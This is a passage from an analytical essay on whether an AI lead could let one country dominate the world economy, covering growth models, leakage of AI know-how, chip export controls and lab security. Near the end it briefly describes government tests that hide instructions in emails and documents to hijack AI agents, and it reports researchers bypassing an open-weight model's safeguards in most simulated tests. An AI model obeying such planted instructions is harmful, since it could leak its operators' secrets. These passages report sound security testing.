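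This reply depends on the leader losing no larger a share of its output than the others. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and everyone else has 40%. If a break in trade cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's to a half, each side ends up with 20% of the original world output, and the leader has lost its majority. A country that relies on Taiwan for its best chips could easily lose more than the others.

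### Whether the leader could keep its technology to itself

Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy discoveries that the leader has to make itself, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent this, the leading country's government would have to ban its own companies from making many profitable sales abroad. Any company that refused to sell abroad would lose business to domestic and foreign rivals. The ban would also make the country poorer in the short run, because the country would be giving up some output to gain a larger share of the world's.

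Davidson adds a reason to expect the technology to spread even if the United States has a big lead in AI. AI can supply almost unlimited thinking, but it still needs workers, factories and raw materials to make physical things, and most of these are outside the United States. An American AI company would earn the most by selling its services to the businesses that have them. For instance, workers in a German factory might use an American system to learn how to build a new kind of robot with their existing machines. If several AI companies compete to serve the factory, its owners might keep most of the gains. The robots would be in Germany, and if they could build more robots, the next generation would be there too.

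If there were only one AI company, it could charge enough for its services to keep most of the profit. It could then gradually buy the factories, or instruct its systems not to help foreigners copy anything. A factory's location would still matter, because the German government, for example, could tax what a factory in Germany produced.

Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He does not know whether any country would make that effort. If the United States led, Americans would have to exclude other democracies from trade and accept lower incomes themselves, which many of them would oppose. A small group that had seized power might make the effort anyway. Davidson thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends today's export controls on chips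 to outgrow authoritarian countries. No single country would then outgrow the world, and the allies would have to keep sharing technology with one another while withholding it from everyone else.

### Whether a winning bloc would split

If a bloc outgrew everyone else, its members would also learn how to do the same to one another. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only among themselves and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25. If a bare majority broke away every time, only two people would remain after seven rounds. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first breakaway.

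Davidson gives four reasons why members might join a bloc despite the risk that it later splits. They might accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A shared ideology, such as support for democracy, could hold the bloc together if no faction within it had an equally strong cause of its own. AI might make it possible to enforce a promise never to split. And if the bloc is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from leaving. Davidson finds the arguments about ideology and government most convincing, but the one about government doesn't apply to an alliance, which he considers the most likely kind of bloc.

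### Resources in space

Superexponential growth cannot last forever, and when the leader reaches the limits of technology, the others can catch up. The leader could prevent this by capturing the Sun's energy, which others cannot copy as they can a technology. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth, so a country that captured the rest could have a billion times as much as the whole planet receives. An economy that doubled every year would take about 30 years to grow by that factor.

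Davidson considers two ways countries might divide the resources of space. If each country claimed resources in proportion to its economy, a country with 90% of world output would take 90% of the solar system's resources and keep that share even after losing its technological lead. This would make its existing advantage permanent without adding to it. But if whoever arrived first could take nearly everything, a country with 60% of world output might end up with more than 90% of the resources. Other countries would have strong reasons to resist this, and Davidson leaves open how large the advantage of arriving first would be.

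The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space, but governments disagree about whether it lets them keep what they extract there. One premise of the argument is that the treaty would not restrain a country with such a large lead.

### Whether a small country could do it

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks Davidson underestimates the leader. In a public exchange about the essay, he argued that China "or even maybe Israel" could outgrow the world if it entered an intelligence explosion six months before anyone else and nobody attacked or blockaded it. He also thought a single company might do so.

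Kokotajlo's main argument is that copying would be too slow. If AI lets the leader develop technology 100 times as fast as people do, foreign engineers working at human speed would take so long to understand one of its products that the product would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that the engineers would have AI too, and that AI should speed up copying at least as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo agreed, provided that both sides had equally good AI. But in the scenario his group published in 2025, when the leader's algorithmic progress is running at 100 times the normal pace, the AI of a project six months behind does not yet match the best human researchers.

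Davidson accepted much of this. He estimated that a six-month lead at that stage might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much more cleverly. But he doubted that the lead would last long enough to matter. A software intelligence explosion has to end at some point, and about six months later the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If factories and robots took many more years to multiply, the followers would still have time to catch up.

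Both agreed that the leader would win if it acquired more than half of the world's physical capital, weighted by how useful each item is for further growth, before the followers' AI caught up. The table shows how quickly the leader's capital would have to double to reach that share in six months if everyone else's did not grow. It uses each country's approximate share of world output as a stand-in for its share of capital.

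| Country | Share of world output | Doublings needed | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 1.6 | 3.8 months |
| China | 17% | 2.3 | 2.6 months |
| Israel | 0.5% | 7.6 | 24 days |

Davidson estimated that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. He thought it was hard to know whether the doubling time could fall below three months so soon after the software explosion. Kokotajlo expected the growth in software and in industry to overlap, which would give the leader a head start in building robots. In his example, Israel would sell software, medicines and games to the rest of the world and spend the income on minerals and converted factories. He admitted the example was contrived, because a United States with more than ten times Israel's computing power would probably catch up fast.

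They also disagreed about companies such as ASML and TSMC. Davidson expected these companies to bargain hard, since they could wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo suggested that the leader could hack them, buy them or hire away their suppliers. Davidson replied that much of the companies' knowledge is on computers without an internet connection or in employees' heads, and that rebuilding ASML's factories from its suppliers' parts would take many months.

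Kokotajlo's case is strongest if a leader can design self-replicating machines almost entirely by thinking. He put the chance that superintelligent systems could build something like tiny, self-copying robots within three months at between 5% and 50%. The research on CRISPR and new materials described earlier weakens his case, because physical experiments took most of the time in that work.

### Poorer countries that adopt AI late

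A country can pull away from countries that adopt technology slowly, even if it does nothing to block the technology's spread. Income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times now, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The author, Rafael Latham-Proença, makes grants there to help poorer countries catch up.

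His model treats the economy as a long list of tasks. A company gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a worker. If a robot costs $50,000 a year, it saves money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where a worker costs $2,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity or the engineers to install the machines. As machines become cheaper, every country automates the same tasks in the same order, but poorer countries do so later. The delay in years is

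D = h × log₂(cost disadvantage)

where h is the time it takes for the cost of machines to halve. If costs halve every three years and machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, the delay is about ten years. This is close to the adoption lags that Comin and Mestieri found for recent technologies once Latham-Proença adds a few years for less intensive use.

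Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, works out what such a delay costs. Let B be the amount that AI adds to annual growth once automation is complete. A poor country that receives this boost D years late ends up with an income lower by a factor of

e^(B × D)

than if it had adopted AI at once. In his central case, growth in the richest countries rises from 2% to 18% over 15 years, so B is 0.16. With a ten-year delay the factor is e^1.6, or about 5. The next table gives the factor for other growth rates and for a longer delay.

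| Growth in the leading economies after automation | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 7.7% (half of the remaining human tasks automated) | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 12.1% (three-quarters automated) | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 18% (all automated) | 5.0 | 25 |

The income gap stops widening once the late adopters receive the full boost. After that it could stay the same, close as the boost fades, or widen again rapidly if growth in the leading countries keeps accelerating. It would also close if poorer countries could copy the new ideas freely and grow faster than the leaders.

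The 18% comes from another theoretical model, and nobody has measured how long countries will take to adopt AI that can do most jobs. Latham-Proença acknowledges that very large returns might make countries adopt it sooner than they adopted telephones or tractors. Assuming only a delay could also be too optimistic, since some countries may never automate as fully as the leaders. The model leaves out trade and the ownership of AI. It counts China among the leading economies, so it describes a group of rich and industrialised countries leaving five billion people behind, rather than one country pulling ahead of all the others.

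### Economists who expect no growth explosion

Everything above depends on AI making economies grow much faster, and most economists who have given forecasts do not expect this. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasts what they expected of the American economy. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. If AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists still expected only 3.5%, and the AI specialists expected 5.3%. The economists thought companies would take decades to adopt the technology, as they had with electricity, and cited an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips as further limits on growth. Experts disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than about how soon it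 would arrive.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a mathematical reason for caution. They argue that production has "weak links", tasks that nobody can skip, so that having far more of everything else does not help much. If AI performed a set of tasks at no cost and in unlimited amounts, total output would rise by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending that now goes to those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The table shows the increase in American output for two sets of tasks.

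| σ | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, at which unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. Even if machines did 95% of the work without limit, output would rise only 3.6-fold, and growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. The last weak link could be checking AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people would still have to do this if AI carried out 99% of the work, and that their checking would limit growth.

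The slow-growth result depends on how fast machines improve. In Jones and Tonetti's preliminary simulations, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues at the historical pace of American business. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040 and explodes shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. That fast case starts with growth of 4.2% a year, whereas forecasters expect the United States to grow 2.6% in 2026 and between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades*.

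Very little of the present growth comes from AI doing people's work. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of rising share prices. The effect is small partly because the United States imports most of the equipment. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable.

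Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they still call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

Other models leave room for a faster rise. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme scenario, without assigning it a probability, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15% a year. That figure does not depend on robots, and faster research contributes very little to it. So weak links do not rule out a burst of rapid growth while AI is taking over many tasks at once, although it could end long before output became infinite. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth would rise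 dramatically if machines did all production, including the production of more machines, which agrees with Jones and Tonetti's result for full automation. Economists disagree about whether the last tasks will ever be automated, and how many decades that will take.

The growth rate also determines how soon a leader could reach half of world output. If the United States grew by 5% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, its share would rise from 25% to 50% in about 57 years, which would give other countries plenty of time to copy its methods. If the United States grew by 15% a year instead, it would take about ten years.

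## How leads are copied, leaked and protected

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argued that when technology advances faster, a shorter lead can be decisive. He drew his examples from warfare since the Industrial Revolution. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and an air force could shoot down planes from thirty years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. He concluded that a country thirty years ahead of all the others could have conquered the world, but no country ever got that far ahead. If AI made progress 10 times faster, thirty years of progress would take three years, and at 100 times faster it would take less than four months. Technology projects often have leads of that length. He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would then be able to dominate the world.

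The leader would have to keep its lead while progress accelerated. In Kokotajlo's model, research produces ideas that each project can publish or keep secret. The leader can use everyone's published ideas as well as its own secrets, so it can pull further ahead of its closest rival even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. He later retracted part of this argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time.

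Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival gains ten ideas a year, it is three years behind. If it gains 100 a year, it is less than four months behind, even though the gap is still 30 ideas.

If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the time lead stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car remains three seconds behind. If the projects share most of their ideas, the time lead shrinks. For example, a leader that starts 30 ideas ahead might gain 100 ideas a year, 90 from published work and ten of its own, while its rival reads the same 90 and finds five. After a year the leader is 35 ideas ahead, but the rival can cover that distance in about four and a half months. To stay three years ahead at this pace, the leader would need almost 300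 secret ideas.

A lead that is short in time could still be dangerous if military strength depends on how many secret ideas a country has. Thirty secret ideas may give the same advantage whether progress is fast or slow, and Kokotajlo accepts that counting them might be a better measure of a lead than time. But a general speed-up in research would not be enough to give the leader a decisive advantage. The leader would also have to do a large share of the important research itself and keep the results secret. Kokotajlo suggests that 30% of that research might be enough.

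### Publication and open-weight models

Developers can learn a lot from a rival's announcement even if it leaves out the method. When OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it included a graph showing that the model's results improved the longer the model worked on a problem. Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, puts R1's training cost at $6 million, compared with about $100 million for American competitors, but notes that its total development cost was probably much higher.

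Followers also benefit from falling costs. According to Abiri, training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. A company that waited those two years could therefore match GPT-3 for about a tenth of the original cost, though GPT-3 was by then two years old.

A developer gives away much more when it publishes a model's weights, the parameters set by training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the open-weight model, modify it or train it further. In 2023, about two-thirds of new foundation models (large models with many uses) were open, up from 44% a year earlier. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted its weights eleven days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. American companies also benefit from open weights. The Decoder's *China is falling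 behind in the AI race* reports that the coding company Cursor built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one.

Open weights do less to spread the capacity for AI-driven research, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), has 744 billion parameters, according to Xataka's *Tenemos un Mythos en casa*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need the memory of ten Nvidia H100 chips. A university can rent ten chips, but a country that wants to run 100,000 copies of the model at useful speeds needs very large data centres.

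### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to give similar answers. This avoids much of the work of producing good training data, although the developer does not obtain the stronger model's weights. AI companies commonly distil their own large models into smaller ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is controversial.

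Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay on competition with China, accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It quotes a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese laboratories use distillation to avoid building their own sources of training data. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency CISA made a similar accusation on 8 September 2026.

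The Chinese government calls the accusations baseless. ABP Live's *China's AI Is Catching Up With the US Faster Than Expected* also quotes Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, who attributes much of Kimi K3's success to the talent, infrastructure and resources that went into it.

Test results offer some indirect evidence of distillation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on popular benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government bodies that test AI models, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that this supports an accusation by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot distilled an Anthropic model. A distilled model would probably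 do best on the kinds of question its developer had asked the original. But a company that did all its own work and concentrated on popular benchmarks could get the same uneven scores.

### Hiring, spying and stolen weights

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, and it later caught up with their former employer. People also move between countries. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google, joined the Chinese company ByteDance in early 2025 to lead its basic AI research. Abiri points out that employment contracts can forbid people to disclose particular secrets but cannot stop them from using their general experience, such as knowing which approaches have failed.

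Some employees take documents as well. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and the software that connects them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In 2023 an outside hacker gained access to OpenAI's internal discussions and stole details of its technology.

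Weights have also leaked. Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model in early 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. Other developers quickly built new models on them. In January 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an older Mistral model. Neither was a frontier model, but a government that stole one would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

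### How far behind the followers are

In late 2026 the best Chinese and open-weight models were about three to nine months behind the American frontier, depending on who measured the gap and how. The two groups only partly overlap. For example, Alibaba has kept its Qwen 4 model closed, and Amazon has an open-weight model called Ergo.

Since 2023, American companies have developed every frontier model, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the four-month gap for open-weight models was up slightly from three months in October 2025. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared benchmark scores on 3 December and found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

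The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's testing body, gets longer gaps. CAISI (2026) explains its method in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI uses models' test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. On its ability scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times better, and it should solve 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI measures the lead in time by finding the earlier American model that performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 Pro. This was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before.

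The benchmarks DeepSeek chose implied a gap of only two months. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, and some were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. On problems from one mathematics competition for high-school students, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44%.

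Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested cyber abilities on 70 narrow tasks and several simulated computer networks, where a model has to plan a long attack. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, was about four months behind the frontier on the narrow tasks and about seven months behind on the networks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Barry's later analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, give similar figures.

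| Source | Period or date | Models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese | 7 on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 on average |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 overall, 4 on cyber |
| The Decoder, on AISI's tests | July 2026 | Open-weight, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | Autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 |
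| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

#### Whether the gap is growing

Measurements of the trend differ. CAISI's chart from May 2026 showed the United States' lead over China growing, while the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap. In July, AISI found that the gap in cyber abilities was smaller than the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter.

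The choice of tests explains some of this. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against comparing models from different years on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the time when it was made. Once most models score close to 100% on an old test, the gap seems to disappear. A new test may be so hard that only the leader does well, which makes the gap look enormous.

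The date of measurement also matters, because a follower's gap is shortest on the day it releases a new model. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, though the model had not changed. By late November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the gap could reach nine months. That estimate is hard to reconcile with Raschka's 93 days, and it is partly a forecast of what new American restrictions might do.

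According to Epoch AI, open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index in early 2026. At the frontier's longer-term pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take seven months. Open-weight models were only four months behind, so the frontier had probably been improving faster than usual. Faster improvement widens the gap in points without adding to the gap in months.

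#### Why the real gap may differ

Most comparisons measure the time between model releases, so they leave out models that companies have built but not released. If an American company uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, and a Chinese company releases its own after one month, the published gap is three months too short. Training on popular benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

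The gap may overstate how much worse off the follower's customers are. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. For a company that needs routine software, a model that is eight months old and costs half as much may be the better choice. AISI also says its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models because it did not tune the models for them.

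Experts in the same field can reach opposite conclusions about which model is better. The security company Semgrep judged GLM-5.2 better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at cybersecurity, but when CAISI tested how well the models could turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%. Both results could be right, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

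By Kokotajlo's original standard, a lead of four to eight months would be decisive only if progress ran about 45 to 90 times faster than it has since the Industrial Revolution.

### Chip export controls

The United States tries to lengthen its lead mainly by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chips are easier to restrict than ideas because a few companies make them and each one is a physical object. The policy has changed direction several times since 2025:

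- **January to May 2025:** President Joe Biden's administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. Trump's administration withdrew it before most of it took effect.
- **April to August 2025:** The government required a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It then allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.
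- **December 2025 and January 2026:** Trump agreed to sales of the H200, a chip more than six times as fast as the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The Commerce Department then set conditions for licences.
- **November 2026:** The department tightened its rules on data centres abroad that rent chips to Chinese companies.

The November rule closed a gap in the law, which covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close the gap, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. Changing the rules is less likely to stop smuggling, which is already illegal. American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with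 diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

The limits on rented chips may already have had an effect. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI delayed new models because it lost access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. Renting had supplied about a third of the computing power China could use to train its most advanced models, so losing it could set Chinese developers back considerably.

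Opponents of the controls warn that they encourage China to make its own chips. DeepSeek has been adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Anthropic replies that China had large programmes to build a chip industry years before the controls began, and that Chinese AI executives describe the chip shortage as a serious problem. Huawei's planned Ascend 950DT would do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin chip. Huawei could partly compensate by connecting more chips, but it would need to make about 25 times as many to match Nvidia on this measure.

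Abiri cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that better algorithms can overcome a lack of hardware. DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip with slower connections to other chips, which Nvidia made for China and could legally sell there until late 2023. R1 therefore shows that a good laboratory can do well with somewhat weaker American chips, but it is poor evidence about what China could do without American chips. A better algorithm also helps the country with more chips, once that country learns about it.

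### Security inside the laboratory

Export controls do little to protect a model that a spy can copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. It defines five security levels, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought no laboratory could reach this level without help from national security agencies.

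One defence against theft relies on the large size of a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the computers that store its models. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying a model the size of GLM-5.2 would take almost nine days, which would give a company time to notice. Anthropic said at the time that its protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states that target it specifically.

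Limits of this kind cannot protect ideas, since an employee can remember a training method or explain it in a page. They also do little against distillation, which trains another model on the answers a company sells to its customers. American companies have begun to counter distillation by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic described stronger defences in October, and DeepSeek is now reportedly struggling with them, according to Tom's Hardware.

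### Withholding the best models

A company can also offer its best model only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws and build complete attacks from them by itself. The company gave access only to trusted organisations, so that they could repair important software before criminals and hostile states had similar tools. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws. The maker of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

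The head start lasted about four months, until Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 with open weights in August. In a test using flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). In another experiment, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two publicly known flaws into an attack, using 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 worth of computing. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests, and users can remove the safeguards altogether because the weights are open.

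Anthropic has an interest in making a competitor's free model look dangerous. However, CAISI separately called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Restricting Mythos Preview also made it harder to distil, because few people could see its answers. Zhipu AI still caught up on this test within months, perhaps through its own research or partly by distilling less capable Anthropic models that were commercially available. In June, the head of Zhipu AI had publicly said that China would have a model of this level sooner than early 2027, the date Elon Musk had predicted.

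Google took a similar step in October 2026, when it opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. Artificial Analysis ranked it first in the world at the time. A government can also restrict a model. In June the American government temporarily blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, while anyone could download GLM-5.2. Such a restriction delays competitors only if they need access to the model to catch up. Meanwhile, the model's owner loses sales that could have paid for more research.

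### Whether the United States can get further ahead

Anthropic believes the United States could gain a much longer lead than it has had so far. *2028* argues that China has the talent, energy and data to compete but not the chips, and that it has kept up mainly by distilling American models, smuggling chips and renting them abroad. If the United States and its allies stopped all three, Anthropic thinks they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects the lead to grow after that, as the extra computing power speeds up AI research.

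Anthropic sells models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, so it would profit from nearly everything it recommends. It also presents the 12 to 24 months as part of a scenario, not as a forecast. Its factual claims about chips and distillation could still be right, and the American government makes many of the same claims.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, expects leads in AI to disappear quickly. His article argues against the idea that governments should abandon safety rules to win a race, because that idea makes sense only if the winner can stay ahead. His main evidence is a ranking in which people compare two chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. The best American model's score was 9.3% higher than the best Chinese model's in January 2024, but only 1.7% higher in February 2025. Over 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage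 points to 0.3.

Both figures probably exaggerate how far China caught up. By the end of 2024 the best models had almost reached the top score on MMLU, which left little room for a gap. The chatbot ranking measures which answers people prefer, and most people do not ask a chatbot to do weeks of research. Percentage differences in the ranking's scores are also hard to interpret, because a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that people prefer the leader's answer. At scores of around 1,400, a 9.3% lead means that people prefer the leader's answer about 68% of the time, and a 1.7% lead means about 53%.

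The gap has not closed since then. Stanford University's 2026 report put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026), and American companies still build all the frontier models. But the American lead has not grown steadily, even though the United States has several times as much computing power as China. The United States has led for years, usually by well under a year.

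Anthropic can reply that nobody has tried to close all the loopholes at once. The rental rule and the new defences against distillation will partly test this. If Chinese models are still only four to eight months behind at the end of 2027, copying and rented chips probably mattered less than Anthropic thinks. If they fall more than a year behind, Abiri's argument that leads cannot last will look much weaker.

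Anthropic and Abiri also disagree less about safety than the titles of their pieces suggest. Anthropic says a close race would make companies cut corners, and wants a long lead partly to give developers time to be careful. Abiri asks whether even a lead of a year or two would justify dropping safety rules, but Anthropic's essay does not propose dropping them.

### Whether automated laboratories would leak less

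Kokotajlo thinks leaks will become much rarer once AI systems do the research. People who know secrets can change jobs, talk to friends or take bribes. If AI does all the research, almost nobody needs to know how the newest methods work, and a foreign government cannot place a human spy among the researchers. He also expects a laboratory with better AI to defend its computers better.

A secret is less likely to leak when fewer people know it. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is over 99% if 1,000 people know the secret, but less than 10% if 20 do.

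Stolen designs could also be obsolete by the time they arrive, like the copied products in Kokotajlo's exchange with Davidson. If a laboratory works 100 times as fast as people do and a spy needs three months to get a design out, the laboratory will have done the equivalent of 25 years of human research in the meantime.

However, an automated laboratory's expertise is stored in files. A spy who copies one engineer's documents today gets a small part of the laboratory's expertise, and the recipient still needs engineers who can use it. Someone who stole the weights of an AI model that does research could run as many copies as their chips allowed. Fewer leaks would not make the leader safer if a single leak could give away almost everything.

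AI agents can also be tricked in ways that people usually cannot. CAISI tests this by hiding instructions in the emails, calendar entries and documents an agent reads, then checking whether the agent follows them. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known attacks CAISI tried, but it was less resistant than American closed models to an automated system that kept adapting its attacks. Spies could use the same method to make an agent send out secrets, and an agent with access to the whole laboratory could reveal more than any employee.

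Having fewer human insiders would also not stop the leaks that come from selling a product. Davidson agreed with Kokotajlo that spying would decline, but he thought that only a small part of technology spreads through spying and that sales and publications matter more. In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies would avoid these leaks because they would "go quiet" and live on investors' money for about five years without selling their best work. So far they have mostly done the opposite, because they need income from customers to expand. As long as they sell access to their strongest models, a competitor can study the models' answers without knowing anyone inside the company.

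## Turning a scientific lead into power over other states

A country six months ahead in AI can prove more theorems and sell better software, but neither forces another government to do anything. To gain power over other states, the country has to turn a discovery into a weapon that works outside the laboratory, manufacture it in quantity and train its armed forces to use it. Even then, a rival may be able to copy the weapon, defend against it or threaten something worse in return.

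### From a discovery to an armed force

Many promising discoveries never become weapons. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Superconducting sensors can detect the slight magnetic disturbance caused by a submarine's metal hull, but they need extreme cold, so they are awkward to use at sea. A material that worked at higher temperatures would help, and AI has shown promise in the search for one, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A navy would also have to build a sensor from the new material and test it in rough water.

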